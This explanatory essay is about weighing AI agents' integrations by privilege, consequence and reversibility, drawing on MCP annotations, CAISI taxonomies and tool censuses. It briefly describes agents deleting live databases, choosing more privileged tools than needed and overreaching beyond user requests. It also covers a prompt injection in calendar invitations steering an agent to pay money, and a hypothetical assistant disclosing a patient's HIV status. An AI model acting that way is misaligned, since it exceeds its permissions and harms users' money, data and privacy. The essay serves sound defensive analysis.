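# Measuring what AI agents can reach by the privileges and consequences of their integrations

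## Counting integrations and weighing what they permit

An artificial intelligence (AI) agent is a system that chooses and uses tools to carry out a task, often over several steps. A tool is a single function the agent can call, such as "read file" or "send payment". Most current agents run on a large language model, which produces only text by itself and needs tools to send a message or change a record. An integration connects an agent to an outside system, such as a mailbox or a bank, and usually offers several tools.

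Many integrations use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard from November 2024 for connecting AI systems to outside software and data. An MCP server is a program that offers one or more tools to agents through MCP. The UK AI Security Institute's *How are AI Agents used?* likens the protocol to a universal plug, because once a server wraps a Google Calendar, a web browser or a cryptocurrency wallet, any compatible agent can use it.

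The simplest way to judge an agent's reach is to count its integrations. The alternative is to weigh each one by what it lets the agent do and by what could happen if the agent made a mistake or someone else took control of it.

### From a calendar to a bank account

Suppose a woman sets up an assistant to read her calendar and tell her when she is free. The calendar service requires authorization, so she gives the assistant a credential, which is a key, token or account that proves it is allowed to act. The assistant's action space, the set of actions it can take with its tools, contains only reading, and the worst result of an ordinary error is a missed appointment.

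Next she lets the assistant send mail, so it can propose a date to a client but also send the wrong document to the wrong client. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), uses nearly the same pair of cases to explain reversibility: an agent that books a meeting wrongly can easily rebook it, while mail to outside parties is harder to take back. Finally she lets the assistant pay bills, which means it can also pay a false one.

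The number of integrations has risen evenly from one to three, but the possible damage has grown unevenly. Adding the payment tool has also made the calendar integration more dangerous, although the calendar integration itself has not changed. Strangers can send calendar invitations containing text that an agent can mistake for an order, an attack that security researchers call prompt injection. While the assistant could only read, a planted order to transfer money had no effect. As Stein points out in *How are AI agents used?* (2026), the paper behind the institute's summary, an agent can act on malicious instructions only when it has tools to act. According to *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, an attacker gains the combined capabilities of all the loaded tools.

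### Why a count misleads

Suppose one agent has forty read-only lookups, such as weather and train times, and another has three integrations that let it send mail, transfer money and delete a live service's database. By count, the first agent has more than thirteen times the reach of the second. But its errors would give someone bad information, while the second agent's could lose a company's money or records. Stein cites incidents in which deployed agents deleted live databases, and attributes them to the agents having tools for irreversible actions.

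The example depends on the forty lookups returning nothing sensitive. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, points to a bank record, which is sensitive even though opening it is only a read. If a few of the forty lookups opened bank statements or patient files, the count would not change, but the comparison would be much closer.

According to *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025), the official MCP server of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, offers more than 90 tools. These include file deletion as well as harmless functions for reading proposed changes. The server could be counted as one integration or as more than 90 tools, but a buyer can't tell from either number whether the agent can delete files. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026), a study of security flaws in 6,137 MCP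 servers, similarly concluded that counting vulnerable servers is not enough, because assessing the risk also requires knowing the nature and severity of the actions they make possible.

### What the proposal records

The proposal is to record what each integration may do, what it may act on, whether anyone can undo the effect, and under whose authority the agent acts. Entries for the integrations in the examples above might look like this.

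| Integration | What it may do | To what | Can anyone undo it? | Under whose authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar | Read entries | The owner's calendar | Reading changes nothing, but nobody can withdraw what the agent has already passed on | Owner's account, with a read-only token |
| Mail | Send messages | Any address | Not reliably after delivery; the owner can send a correction | Owner's account, in her name |
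| Payments | Transfer money | Any payee, up to a set limit | Only if the bank or the payee cooperates | Owner's bank account |
| Production database | Delete records | All customer tables | The administrator can restore a backup, minus whatever is newer than the backup | A company service account |

The entry under "to what" has to be more specific than the tool's name. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that developers should define privilege at several levels, including the arguments passed in a call, such as the particular recipient, file path or amount. The same mail software may be limited to colleagues in one integration and able to reach anyone in another.

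The table needs a separate column for whether an action can be undone, because readers can't infer this from the other columns. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, start from the observation that permission to call a tool does not establish whether a mistake is recoverable. For the database, that depends on the company's backup practices, which no description of the tool mentions.

A tool may offer an operation that the agent cannot carry out. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) notes that the use of a tool's operations depends on the authority available to the agent. For example, a "delete" tool cannot delete anything if the credential allows only reading. A list of tools can also understate an agent's access. Stein notes that ChatGPT can reach a user's Google Drive through a dedicated Drive tool, through a browser tool combined with the user's login,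 or through a code-execution tool combined with the right access tokens. Searching a list of integrations for "Drive" would miss the last two routes. The quantity to measure is therefore effective permission, meaning what the agent can do within the combined limits of the tool, the credential, the agent software and the target system.

A record with one row per integration can still miss risks, as the calendar invitation example showed. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) argues that permissions that look harmless individually can add up to a risk that no permission-by-permission review catches. One of its examples is an agent that has no access to sensitive data but can approve other people's access. Its row would suggest little risk. A reviewer can find such combinations by reading across the rows, but not from a total of "four integrations", which leaves out what each one permits.

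### Privilege, consequence, autonomy and capability

Privilege and consequence are easy to confuse when discussing powerful agents. Privilege is what an integration allows the agent to do to a system: read, add, change, delete or administer. Consequence is what could happen to people, money, data or equipment if a permitted action were wrong or if someone abused it. Deleting a customer database takes the same privilege as deleting a scratch file but could have far greater consequences. Yan's scheme for labelling tools separates the two, with one label for the type of action, another for the sensitivity of the data, and a third for whether the effect reaches beyond the user's own environment.

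Privilege is also easier for an outsider to establish than consequence. Establishing privilege mostly requires inspecting tools and credentials, while establishing consequence requires knowing where the tool is used. NIST's *Lessons Learned from the Consortium* (August 2025) says that a taxonomy that sorts tools by risk will depend on the conditions of deployment. Any figure for consequence based on a public list of tools is therefore partly a guess about typical use.

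Autonomy is how far the agent acts without supervision. Stein holds that it depends on how the system is configured, not on which tools it has. For instance, the coding agent Claude Code has a setting that skips its requests for permission. IMDA uses a software engineering agent to illustrate that action space and autonomy can vary independently. One version searches and reads any file on its own initiative but cannot write, so it has a small action space and considerable autonomy. Another browses the web and modifies files, but a person must approve each step or it must follow a fixed procedure, so it has a large action space and little autonomy.

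When a payment tool always waits for a person's approval, it is safer to record the payment as permitted and note the approval step separately, as a fact about autonomy. IMDA groups human approval with access controls, as limits on both action space and autonomy, which makes sense if the person reliably rejects bad payments. Yan's experiment gives some reason to doubt that. It had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Among participants who had written their own standing rules, 148 of these overreaching actions went through, and participants had approved 133 of them when the system asked. Participants who approved every action one at a time did better, so the design of the approval step matters a good deal, and results from a simulation may not carry over to real payments.

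Capability is what the underlying model can do. Stein calls one part of it goal complexity, the ability to break a high-level objective into steps and pursue it over a long time, which depends on the model and its memory. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) says permissions determine whether a system may use its capabilities through the means available to it. A mediocre model with bank credentials can make payments that a brilliant model with a read-only calendar cannot. Models also differ in how they use the same freedom. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites a test over 544 scenarios in which six of eleven agents chose a more privileged tool than the job needed in over 30% of cases.

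IMDA's list of risk factors suggests how the four ideas fit together. It treats the scope and reversibility of actions as factors in how severe a failure would be, and autonomy as a factor in how likely one is. Access to outside systems appears under both headings, because an agent can leak data to those systems and can also be attacked through them. Capability also blurs the division, because what an agent can achieve with a tool that runs any code depends heavily on what code the model can write.

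### Where the proposal comes from

The elements of the proposal had been suggested before anyone made a research programme of them. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents*, a manual for developers from April 2025, recommends rating every tool low, medium or high, based on factors such as read-only versus write access, reversibility, the account permissions the tool requires, and financial impact. These factors are close to the four columns above. NIST's document reports on a workshop of about 140 experts, who came up with seven ways to classify agent tools. These included access patterns, severity and reversibility of harm, and autonomy. Some participants favoured combining several classifications.

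Stein's March 2026 paper argues that tools are the right thing to examine. An agent's capacity to do computer work depends on its autonomy, goal complexity and action space. Other researchers had reviewed how the first two affect risk, so Stein examines the third, and holds that "Tools define an AI agent's action space". The model determines how strongly an agent tends towards misaligned behaviour, meaning actions its user did not intend, but whether that tendency ends in harm depends on the tools. A misaligned agent with only reasoning tools can deceive its user, but it cannot itself wipe a disk. A survey of tools can therefore show where harm is possible before any has occurred. Stein carried one out as the number of public MCP tools grew from about 4,888 to 177,436.

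The survey sorts tools into those for perception, reasoning and action, a division Stein expects to become less useful. Once most of the tools in use fall under "action", the label no longer separates a calendar entry from a wire transfer. Stein therefore suggests that future taxonomies distinguish actions by their duration, reversibility, consequentiality and degree of modification, perhaps with different versions for different sectors. These properties don't always go together. A ten-minute outage is short but can't be undone, and correcting one word in a contract is a small modification that may be very consequential.

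That list omits authority, which the proposal takes from computer security. The field's principle of least privilege, which dates from the 1970s, is that every user or program should have only the permissions its job requires. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, an entry in a widely used list of software vulnerabilities, draws distinctions similar to those above, tracing damaging actions by AI systems to excessive functionality, excessive permissions or excessive autonomy.

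The argument that tools define the action space is weakest for general-purpose tools. It holds for an agent that can move a mouse and click, but an inspector learns very little from it, since the agent can do most of what a person at that computer could. Stein concedes that the survey method cannot meaningfully classify what agents do with such tools, and that monitoring will become less informative if the tools keep spreading.

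### Who wants the measure, and what a count still does well

Stein's monitoring is part of a collaboration between the UK AI Security Institute and the Bank of England, which is concerned about how agents might affect payments and financial stability. In the United States, a January 2026 notice in the Federal Register (2026) noted that some organisations already secure their agents by least privilege. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that, to apply this principle, developers should fit permissions to the current task, deployers should decide which actions need fresh authorisation, and cloud platforms should supply the isolated environments that enforce these limits.

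Developers want a rating that their software can act on, for example by pausing before a high-risk call. IMDA describes how Dayos, an automation company, did this for an agent that handles internal IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request on how severe a mistake would be, whether it could be reversed, and whether a person could realistically review it. The agent handles about 60% of requests alone, needs an engineer's approval for 30%, and does not handle the remaining 10%, which include production deployments and security changes. Dayos put password resets in the lowest tier. A security team might object, because a reset granted to the wrong person gives away an account. The two sides would agree on what the agent is allowed to do but disagree about the consequences.

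Security teams also have reason to look beyond the number of integrations because a single integration can gain permissions for years without changing the count. *MCP-38* describes how permissions accumulate as servers evolve, because new features require additional access and nobody revokes the old access when a feature is no longer used.

Counting integrations still has advantages. It takes few resources, a program can do it from public data, and nobody has to judge how bad a mistaken email is. Stein rates the monitoring of public tools as strong on early warning and efficiency, poor at identifying who uses the tools, and only partly able to cover high-stakes uses, many of which are private. The warning can come several months ahead. An unofficial MCP server for Google Calendar appeared on GitHub on 5 December 2024. Anthropic added a ready-made calendar tool to its own assistant in April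 2025, and OpenAI did the same in August.

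## Read-only access and write access

The simplest way to grade an integration is by whether it lets the agent only read a system or also change it. A read-only tool returns information without changing the system, while a write tool adds, edits, deletes or sends something. Most published figures on what agents can do depend on some form of this distinction, though definitions vary.

### CAISI's two taxonomies

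The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, published two taxonomies of agent tools in August 2025. The first groups tools by purpose. Perception tools let a model observe something, such as an internal database or internet search results. Reasoning tools, such as calculators and memory stores, help it process the information it has. Action tools let it affect its environment directly. CAISI lists seven types of action tools: authentication, computer use, running code, software extensions such as a calendar, physical extensions such as a robotic arm, interaction with people, and interaction with other agents.

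The second taxonomy is about limits, and it has three levels of permission. CAISI explains them mostly by example, but the definitions are fairly clear:

- With read-only permission, the agent's calls do not change the state of the system.
- With constrained write permission, they can change it, but only in restricted ways. The tool may offer few operations, or the developer may have fenced in a tool that would otherwise be almost unlimited, such as one that runs code.
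- With unrestricted write permission, which CAISI simply calls "write", no such restriction applies.

CAISI then crosses these levels with the environment in which the agent works. Its examples, slightly expanded, form this grid.

| Environment | Read-only | Constrained write | Unrestricted write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | Looking up passages in a document collection before answering (retrieval-augmented generation) | Using one application through its own interface | A coding agent in a trusted code repository |
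| Untrusted | Deep research on the open internet | Operating a web browser | Operating a whole computer |

Write access increases the damage a wrong action could do. Reading material that anyone could have written increases the chance that a stranger's text will cause a wrong action. An agent that operates a whole computer has both problems. A research agent on the open internet can be misled into writing a false report, but it can't delete anything. A coding agent in a trusted repository is harder for outsiders to manipulate, but it can still wreck the code by mistake.

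The grid doesn't rank every pair of cells. For example, it can't be used to decide which is safer, the coding agent or the agent in the browser, because the coding agent has wider permissions but the browser agent has a worse environment. CAISI suggests that users could add finer levels of write permission or trust.

It can be hard to tell from an integration's name which row it belongs in. Strangers can send mail, so an agent that reads the inbox through a mail integration is working with untrusted material. The integration can still seem to belong in the upper row, because it uses one application through its own interface. A code repository has the same problem if the public can post comments in it.

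### Labels that developers attach to their tools

MCP records some of this in tool annotations, which are labels that a server attaches to a tool to describe its behaviour. The labels are meant for the client, the part of the agent software that connects to servers and can ask the user before making a call. Apart from a display title, there are four annotations, all introduced in March 2025 and all either true or false.

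| Annotation | Meaning when true | Default | What a client might do when it is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | The tool does not modify its environment | False | Skip the confirmation step |
| destructiveHint | The tool may make destructive changes, as opposed to only adding things | True | Show a warning first |
| idempotentHint | Repeating a call with the same arguments is safe | False | Retry after a failure |
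| openWorldHint | The tool deals with outside entities, not a closed domain | True | Check the output for untrusted content |

The first annotation separates CAISI's read-only column from the other two, and the last roughly separates its rows. No annotation distinguishes constrained from unrestricted writing. destructiveHint instead separates write tools that only add something from those that can do more. "Destructive" therefore does not mean "irreversible", since a tool that sends email arguably only adds something, even though nobody can reliably take the email back.

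If a tool has no annotations, a client that follows the specification must assume by default that the tool can make changes, including destructive ones, is unsafe to repeat and reaches outside systems. These defaults are sensible for a client deciding whether to ask the user first, but a researcher who used them to count dangerous tools would wrongly include an unannotated weather lookup.

Clients must also treat the annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, because the developer who writes the server also writes the annotations, and nothing in the protocol ensures they are accurate. The Model Context Protocol project's blog notes that a server can declare a tool read-only and still delete the user's files. When reviewing the original proposal, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked how a client could use a flag it knows it can't trust. Another reviewer,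 Basil Hosmer, argued that clients should ignore annotations from untrusted servers entirely. In the end, the specification called every annotation a hint and let each client decide how much weight to give it.

A false label is more dangerous when it marks a destructive tool as read-only, because the client may then skip the confirmation that would have let the user stop it. Marking a harmless tool as destructive only causes an unnecessary warning. A company that runs its own servers can reasonably skip confirmation for tools labelled read-only, but someone who has installed an unknown server from the internet can't. The blog says that most clients don't make this distinction and treat any installed server as trusted. It recommends network controls or sandboxing (running the tool in an isolated environment) for anyone who needs a guarantee.

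### How many tools have labels, and how many labels are wrong

Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, queried every remotely hosted server in the official MCP registry in July 2026. About half returned tools, 98,291 in total, and 74.0% of these had at least one of the four annotations. But one publisher supplied 45.0% of the tools and filled in all four annotations on every one. Without that publisher, the share with at least one annotation falls to 52.8%.

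The figure is lower still for servers that users install on their own machines. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, tried to start 400 of these servers, drawn at random. Only 195 worked, and 58.8% of their 2,766 tools had no annotations. Every server with tools had annotated either all of them (72 servers) or none (122), so a missing annotation seems to reflect the developer's habits more than the tool itself. Afsar had earlier tested a hand-picked set of reference and popular servers, where only 41.5% of tools lacked annotations. Studies that sample well-known servers will therefore tend to overstate how common annotations are.

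Counts of destructive tools depend heavily on how unlabelled tools are treated. In Trofimov and Novikov's census, developers label only 3.1% of tools as destructive. But another 26.0% have no annotations, and MCP's defaults require a client to assume that these are destructive too, which brings the total to at least 29%. Without the dominant publisher, the two figures are 3.2% and at least 50%. Neither is a good estimate of how many tools can destroy something, because the lower figure relies on developers to label their tools and the higher one includes harmless unlabelled tools, such as weather lookups.

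There is less evidence on how often the labels are wrong. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimates from source code that 5.4% of the destructive tools its search flagged are labelled read-only or non-destructive and have no confirmation step of their own. The figure rises to at least 10.6% when destructive tools that the search missed are included. Some of these cases may reflect disagreement about what "destructive" means, since Yao and colleagues count sending a message as destructive and a developer could reasonably call it additive. Written descriptions can also be inaccurate. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) compared descriptions with code across 2,214 servers and found widespread mismatches, including side effects that the descriptions left out.

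The annotations have changed little. About a year after their introduction, the MCP blog listed five open proposals for new annotations or related features. The most developed, from GitHub and OpenAI, would add labels for trust and for data sensitivity. The protocol had a major revision in July 2026, and Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists the removal of protocol-level sessions first. The project still lists the GitHub and OpenAI proposal as a draft under discussion. Trofimov and Novikov's census, taken the day before the revision, recorded the same four hints that MCP had introduced in 2025.

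### Stein's census of 177,436 tools

Because so many tools are unlabeled, a survey of the whole field needs another way to distinguish read-only access from write access. Stein had a language model classify the tools from their documentation.

Stein collected servers from GitHub, a registry called Smithery, and two well-known lists. The GitHub search covered repositories with at least one star (a public bookmark) that contained the phrase "mcp server" in their name, description, tags or readme (the file that introduces a project). Stein removed duplicates and projects without stars, then had Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from Anthropic, discard entries that were only documentation or unrelated code. Servers also had to define their tools clearly. These steps reduced 73,338 candidates to 19,388 servers, which offered 177,436 tools in total.

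Stein collected the documentation for each server once, in October 2025 for older servers and in February 2026 for newer ones. The census therefore shows when new servers appeared, but not how existing servers changed. If a developer published a read-only server in January 2025 and added a delete function that summer, the census would date the delete function to January.

To classify the tools, Stein gave the same model each tool's name, description and inputs, with some context about the server, and asked it to choose one of the types in CAISI's first taxonomy. The type determines whether a tool counts as perception, reasoning or action. Fourteen people with postgraduate degrees in machine learning each labelled 100 tools without seeing the model's answers, and agreed with the model 81% of the time. Fleiss' kappa was 0.7. It measures agreement among several raters, corrected for chance,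 and equals 1 when they agree completely. This is fairly good agreement, but the people and the model all judged from descriptions, so they could all have made the same mistake if a description left out a side effect.

Stein estimated use by matching the servers to monthly download figures from NPM and PyPI, the standard public package sources for JavaScript and Python. Only 3,854 servers, about a fifth of the total, had such figures. The results below cover the whole period from November 2024 to February 2026.

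| Type of tool | Share of published tools | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 50.6% | 31.7% |
| Reasoning | 13.4% | 3.3% |
| Action | 36.0% | 64.8% |

Half of the tools that developers published were for observing, but tools for acting made up nearly two-thirds of downloads. The share of action tools in monthly downloads rose from 27% at the start of the period to 65% at the end. The share for the whole period is almost the same as the share for the last month because the early months hardly affect the total. Monthly downloads grew from about 80,000 in January 2025 to 14 million in February 2026.

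Stein's summary on the institute's website gives action tools' starting share of monthly downloads as 24%, while the paper gives it as 27%. The summary is probably based on an earlier version of the data, since several of its other figures end in January 2026 while the paper's continue to February. The share of published tools is a separate measure, as is the series for servers from registered companies, in which the action share rose from 21% to 71%.

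"Action" in this census also doesn't quite mean "write". CAISI's taxonomy counts running code as an action even when it happens in a sandbox and changes nothing outside it. The taxonomy also counts an internal database as something the agent perceives, although many database tools accept changes. The first error makes the action share overstate write access, the second makes it understate it, and the census gives no way to tell which error is larger.

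### Constrained and unconstrained environments

Stein also classified each server by whether it gives access to a constrained environment, meaning one fixed service or data source, or an unconstrained one, such as the web or a whole computer. CAISI uses "constrained" to describe the agent's permissions, while Stein uses it to describe the agent's environment. CAISI therefore lists operating a browser under constrained write, while Stein treats the web as an unconstrained environment. Both classifications are reasonable, because a browser offers a limited set of operations, such as clicking and typing, but an agent can use them on any website. Stein's examples of unconstrained access are deep research, browser use and computer use, which are the three entries in the untrusted row of CAISI's grid.

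Servers for unconstrained environments grew from 41% to 50% of downloads over the sixteen months. Their share of published servers stayed near 21%, so the shift came from what people chose to install. Over the whole period, they accounted for 45.4% of downloads but only 14.3% of published tools. Stein found that 94% of these downloads involved the ability to act, whereas 95% of downloaded perception tools worked in constrained environments. On CAISI's grid, installations for reading are mostly in the upper left, and many of those for writing are in the lower right.

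These figures are less reliable than the ones for action tools. Six experts checked the labels on 100 servers each and agreed with the model 72% of the time, with a kappa of only 0.3. The rise is also smaller, at nine percentage points compared with 38. A few popular servers, such as Microsoft's Playwright server for controlling a browser, drove much of the growth in action tools. Misclassifying one of those would affect the results far more than misclassifying hundreds of servers that hardly anyone installs.

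### What a download measures

NPM and PyPI count downloads of whole servers, because nobody can download a single tool. To calculate shares for types of tool, Stein assumed that one installation equals one use of every tool on the server. If server *i* has *d* downloads and *n* tools, of which *a* are action tools, the action share is

Σ(*dᵢ* × *aᵢ*) / Σ(*dᵢ* × *nᵢ*).

If a server has nine read tools and one write tool and people download it 100 times, the formula records 900 read uses and 100 write uses, an action share of 10%. But every installation included the write tool, so 100% of installations came with the ability to change something.

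The formula also gives more influence to servers with more tools. Suppose another 100 people install a server with a single tool that runs any command on their computer. This server adds 100 uses, a tenth of what the first server added, although its one tool can do far more. The action share for the two servers together is 200 out of 1,100, or 18%, even though all 200 installations provided write access.

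The formula can also overstate how many installations provided write access. If a server with ten write tools and a server with one read tool each have 100 downloads, the formula gives an action share of 91%, although only half of the installations provided write access. Stein's 65% could therefore be higher or lower than the share of installations that included an action tool.

Counting servers avoids the problem. In the paper's data, 11,174 of the 19,388 servers (58%) have at least one action tool, while 36.0% of individual tools are action tools. Among servers with download figures, 64% have at least one. A measure of access would count servers this way and weight each by its downloads.

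Even that would measure only what an installation offers, since the user might have given the server a read-only credential or turned off its write tools. GitHub's MCP server has a read-only mode, which about 17% of users turn on, according to the MCP blog. That suggests most users keep the write tools available, though an unknown number may have limited the agent through their credentials instead.

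### Installations compared with calls

Download counts are also weak evidence of what agents do after installation. Stein warns that the figures may mostly show which tools developers are trying out. The figures leave out remotely run servers and the ready-made connectors in commercial chatbots, and they count ten downloads when one developer sets up the same server on ten new machines.

Atlassian, which makes the project-tracking program Jira and the document system Confluence, reports that its MCP server handles more than five million tool calls every working day. It says that nearly a third of these are writes, such as creating a task or updating its status, which comes to roughly 1.6 million changes a day.

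This is about half of Stein's 65%, but the two figures are compatible because Stein's is a share of the tools on installed servers and Atlassian's is a share of calls. An agent that updates a task will often search for it first, open it and read the comments, making three reads for one write. If every user's agent worked this way, they would all make changes, but only a quarter of the calls would be writes. Atlassian's server also gives access to one company's products, which belongs under constrained write in CAISI's grid, whereas much of the growth in Stein's figures comes from browser and computer control, where an action may be as small as a mouse click.

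Atlassian's figure comes from a promotional article that presents the writes as a sign of the product's success. The article doesn't define a write or give the period of the count. The figure also covers only one vendor, so it can't represent agents in general. Still, it measures what agents did, which a census of public tools can't do.

An agent's permissions are more relevant to its reach than the share of its calls that write. An agent that reads a customer database 10,000 times and deletes it once has a write share of 0.01%, but its permission to delete was part of its reach before it made any calls. The share of calls is more useful for estimating how often something could go wrong, because each write is another chance for a mistake.

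### Three cases that are hard to classify

#### A query tool that accepts changes

Many database tools have a single function that takes a command and runs it. The command might retrieve last month's orders or delete the table that contains them. The instructions Stein gave the classifying model list "database queries" under perception, so the model could easily classify a tool named "run query" as perception.

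An MCP annotation applies to a tool as a whole, so an honest developer has to label the tool for the worst thing it can do. If one tool both looks up and changes orders, the developer can't label it read-only, and the client may ask for confirmation every time the agent looks up an order. Users who see that question fifty times a day may stop reading it. A developer can avoid this by splitting the tool into one for queries and one for changes. A draft proposal for MCP would let the client send the arguments to the server before a call and receive labels for that call alone.

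A query tool, like any other tool, can do only what its credential allows, so its name and label are not enough to classify it. The same tool should count as read-only when its database account can only read, and as unrestricted write when the account is an administrator's.

#### A web request that triggers an action

A tool that fetches web pages can cause changes, even though it appears only to read. It sends an address and receives text, but opening an address can also unsubscribe the user from a mailing list, confirm a booking or start a job on a company's server. By convention, a request to retrieve a page shouldn't change anything, but website owners don't always follow the convention.

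Whether such a tool qualifies for readOnlyHint depends on what counts as its environment. The tool changes nothing on the user's own computer. But if its environment includes every website it can contact, no developer can guarantee that it is read-only, because the effect of a request depends on how other people built those sites. The openWorldHint annotation does apply, but it was designed to warn the client about what might come back from outside, and it doesn't indicate whether the request will change something there.

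CAISI classifies deep research as read-only, which is fair for most of what a research agent does. A stricter assessor could restrict the tool to a list of approved addresses and check whether opening any of them triggers an action. If the tool can open any address, especially if it uses the owner's logins, it is safer to record limited write access, because some requests could trigger actions even though most only read.

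#### Reading medical records

A clinic might have an AI assistant whose only tool looks up patient files. Because the files are in the clinic's own system, the assistant belongs in the trusted, read-only cell of CAISI's grid, the mildest of the six. In Stein's census, the tool would count as perception. Under MCP, the developer could truthfully set readOnlyHint to true, and the client could then skip the confirmation step.

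Suppose a receptionist asks when a patient's next appointment is, and the assistant gives the time and adds that the visit is about the patient's HIV treatment. The assistant has not changed the clinic's records. The only harm is that the receptionist has learned something she had no right to know, and restoring a backup cannot undo that.

An assistant with only read access can still cause harm by disclosing what it reads, because it can pass on information in its answer to the user without a write tool. For theft by outsiders, it is often useful to treat read access as harmless until the agent can also send information out, since the danger comes from combining a tool that reads private data with one that sends it elsewhere. Real cases can be difficult to classify as harms from reading or from acting. The incidents that Stein blames on tools for acting include mistakes that exposed hundreds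 of thousands of patient records.

The clinic could reduce the risk by limiting what the assistant can read, for example to appointment times without the reason for the visit. The tool's permission level would still be read-only, but the possible harm would be considerably smaller. Yan's separate label for sensitive data would show this difference, and the draft from GitHub and OpenAI would allow a similar label in MCP. Using such labels, an assessor could reasonably give read-only access to full patient files a higher weight than write access to the staff lunch rota.

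## Reversible and irreversible actions

The labels "read" and "write" describe what a call does to a system, but not whether its effects can be undone. If an agent deletes the staff lunch rota, someone can restore it in five minutes, provided last week's copy is still in a folder. An agent that only reads a patient's diagnosis can do permanent harm by showing it to the receptionist, because the disclosure can't be reversed.

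### Undone by whom, by when and at what cost

A useful entry on an action's reversibility states who can undo the action, how long they have, how much work it takes, and what stays different afterwards. Suppose an agent deletes a shared folder. The company's administrator can restore it for 30 days, but the employee who runs the agent lacks the access to do so, and after 30 days nobody can. Even if the administrator restores the folder promptly, its sharing settings are lost, so someone has to spend an hour inviting people again. Recording this deletion only as "reversible" or "irreversible" would therefore be misleading.

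*POLAR* (2026), which describes a system that looks for a way to undo a tool call before letting it run, gives a simpler definition from classical planning. An action is reversible if some sequence of further actions restores the initial state. This definition works well when one agent controls everything in a small world. In an office, the sequence may exist but require someone else's password, or the initial state may be unknown because nobody saved a copy.

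Waghmare and Sufi set three requirements for exact restoration:

- A version history or a copy made beforehand contains the whole previous state.
- Whoever is doing the undoing already has the authority to write that state back, without another person's help.
- No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

An audit log of every deleted row meets the requirement for a record, but someone who can't write to the database can't use it to restore the rows. Nor can a log undo the fact that customers have already seen a wrong price.

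Time limits are harder to track when one action sets off others. *NaSh* (2025), a design for a program that turns ordinary language into computer commands, proposes that every service return an "undo context" with its reply, stating any deadline and other conditions for undoing the call. If a travel agency's system books a flight that the customer can cancel within 24 hours and a hotel she can cancel within a week, the combined booking would carry the earlier deadline. The proposal also allows for partial undoing. A cloud provider might let a customer shut down a server she started by mistake but still charge her for it.

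### Rollback, amends and escaped effects

People use "undo" to mean different things. Rollback returns a system to a former state, as when an administrator restores yesterday's copy of a file. Compensation means taking a second action to offset the first. A refund, for example, returns a customer's money, but she has still been without it for a few days, and both transactions stay on her statement. Some effects are beyond the owner's control. If an agent publishes a password, the owner can limit the damage by changing it, but can't retrieve the copies that strangers have made.

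*Revisable by Design* (2026), a theory of agents whose instructions change while they work, uses four similar classes: actions that leave nothing to undo, actions with an exact inverse, actions that someone can compensate for at a cost, and actions that no one can compensate for. One action can have effects in several classes. For example, an agent that posts a message in a company chat can delete the message, but colleagues who have read it still know what it said.

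It is easy to mistake an action that only partly reverses another for one that restores the exact earlier state. Waghmare and Sufi tested a tool that creates tables in SQLite, a common database program. When the new table used automatic numbering, deleting it left behind an empty internal table that had not existed before, though this is probably harmless. They had also rated saving a set of changes in Git, the standard system for tracking versions of code, as exactly reversible, but found that the documented undo command failed to restore everything when the user was partway through merging two versions.

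The scale has five levels, from R0 for calls that change nothing to R4, which includes anything the agent deliberately sends to outsiders, even if the sender can delete the stored copy. Notifications triggered by a change don't count, so a tool that edits a shared document is rated only for the edit, even if the software automatically emails the document's followers. Other assessors could reasonably count those emails.

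Waghmare and Sufi applied the scale to 536 tools on 20 MCP servers. They rated 333 tools as R0 and 115 of the other 203 as R4. These ratings are drafts, and a check of 148 of them suggests caution. Sufi, working largely from an AI system's suggestions, agreed with only 75 of the draft ratings and chose a higher level for 67. Some of the differences involved assumptions about who could carry out the recovery and whether an outsider might have seen the change. An assessor usually cannot learn either from a tool's description.

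### Destructive, irreversible and unsafe to repeat

The "destructive" annotation in the Model Context Protocol describes whether a tool removes or overwrites something, not whether the owner can recover it. Idempotence, a separate property, means that repeating a call has no further effect. The following examples show how the three properties can combine.

| Action | Destructive? | Can the owner undo it? | Safe to repeat? |
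|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a file that has a backup | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Delete the only copy of a file | Yes | No | Yes |
| Add a row to a private spreadsheet | No | Yes | No |
| Send an email to a customer | No | No | No |
| Put a password on a public web page | No | No | Yes |

A client that warned only about destructive tools would interrupt the user over the backed-up file but not over the email or the published password. MCP's label for tools that reach outside entities would cover some of the missed cases, because an email usually goes to an outsider.

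Waghmare and Sufi converted the annotations to their own five reversibility levels to measure how well the annotations indicate reversibility. For 118 of the 481 tools they could compare, the result differed from their own rating. Under their approval policy, relying on the annotations would have skipped human approval for 20 tools that needed it according to the ratings, and required approval for 41 that did not. No combination of annotations can express that someone could make amends for an action at a limited cost. Because the ratings are drafts, the figures show how much the two methods disagree but not which is right.

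Idempotence matters because an agent often doesn't know whether a call has worked. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent renewing a subscription. The payment service charges the customer, but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. The agent receives an error and tries again, which charges the customer a second time.

One study tested agents on 12 simulated business workflows, running each trial once normally and once with a lost confirmation. The agents completed 83.54% of the normal runs. Among the trials they could complete normally, they recovered from the lost confirmation 46.72% of the time. Simply trying again produced a duplicate effect in 53.33% of trials. The main study used two small open models, so the exact rates may not apply to stronger ones. Two commercial models showed the same gap between normal work and recovery.

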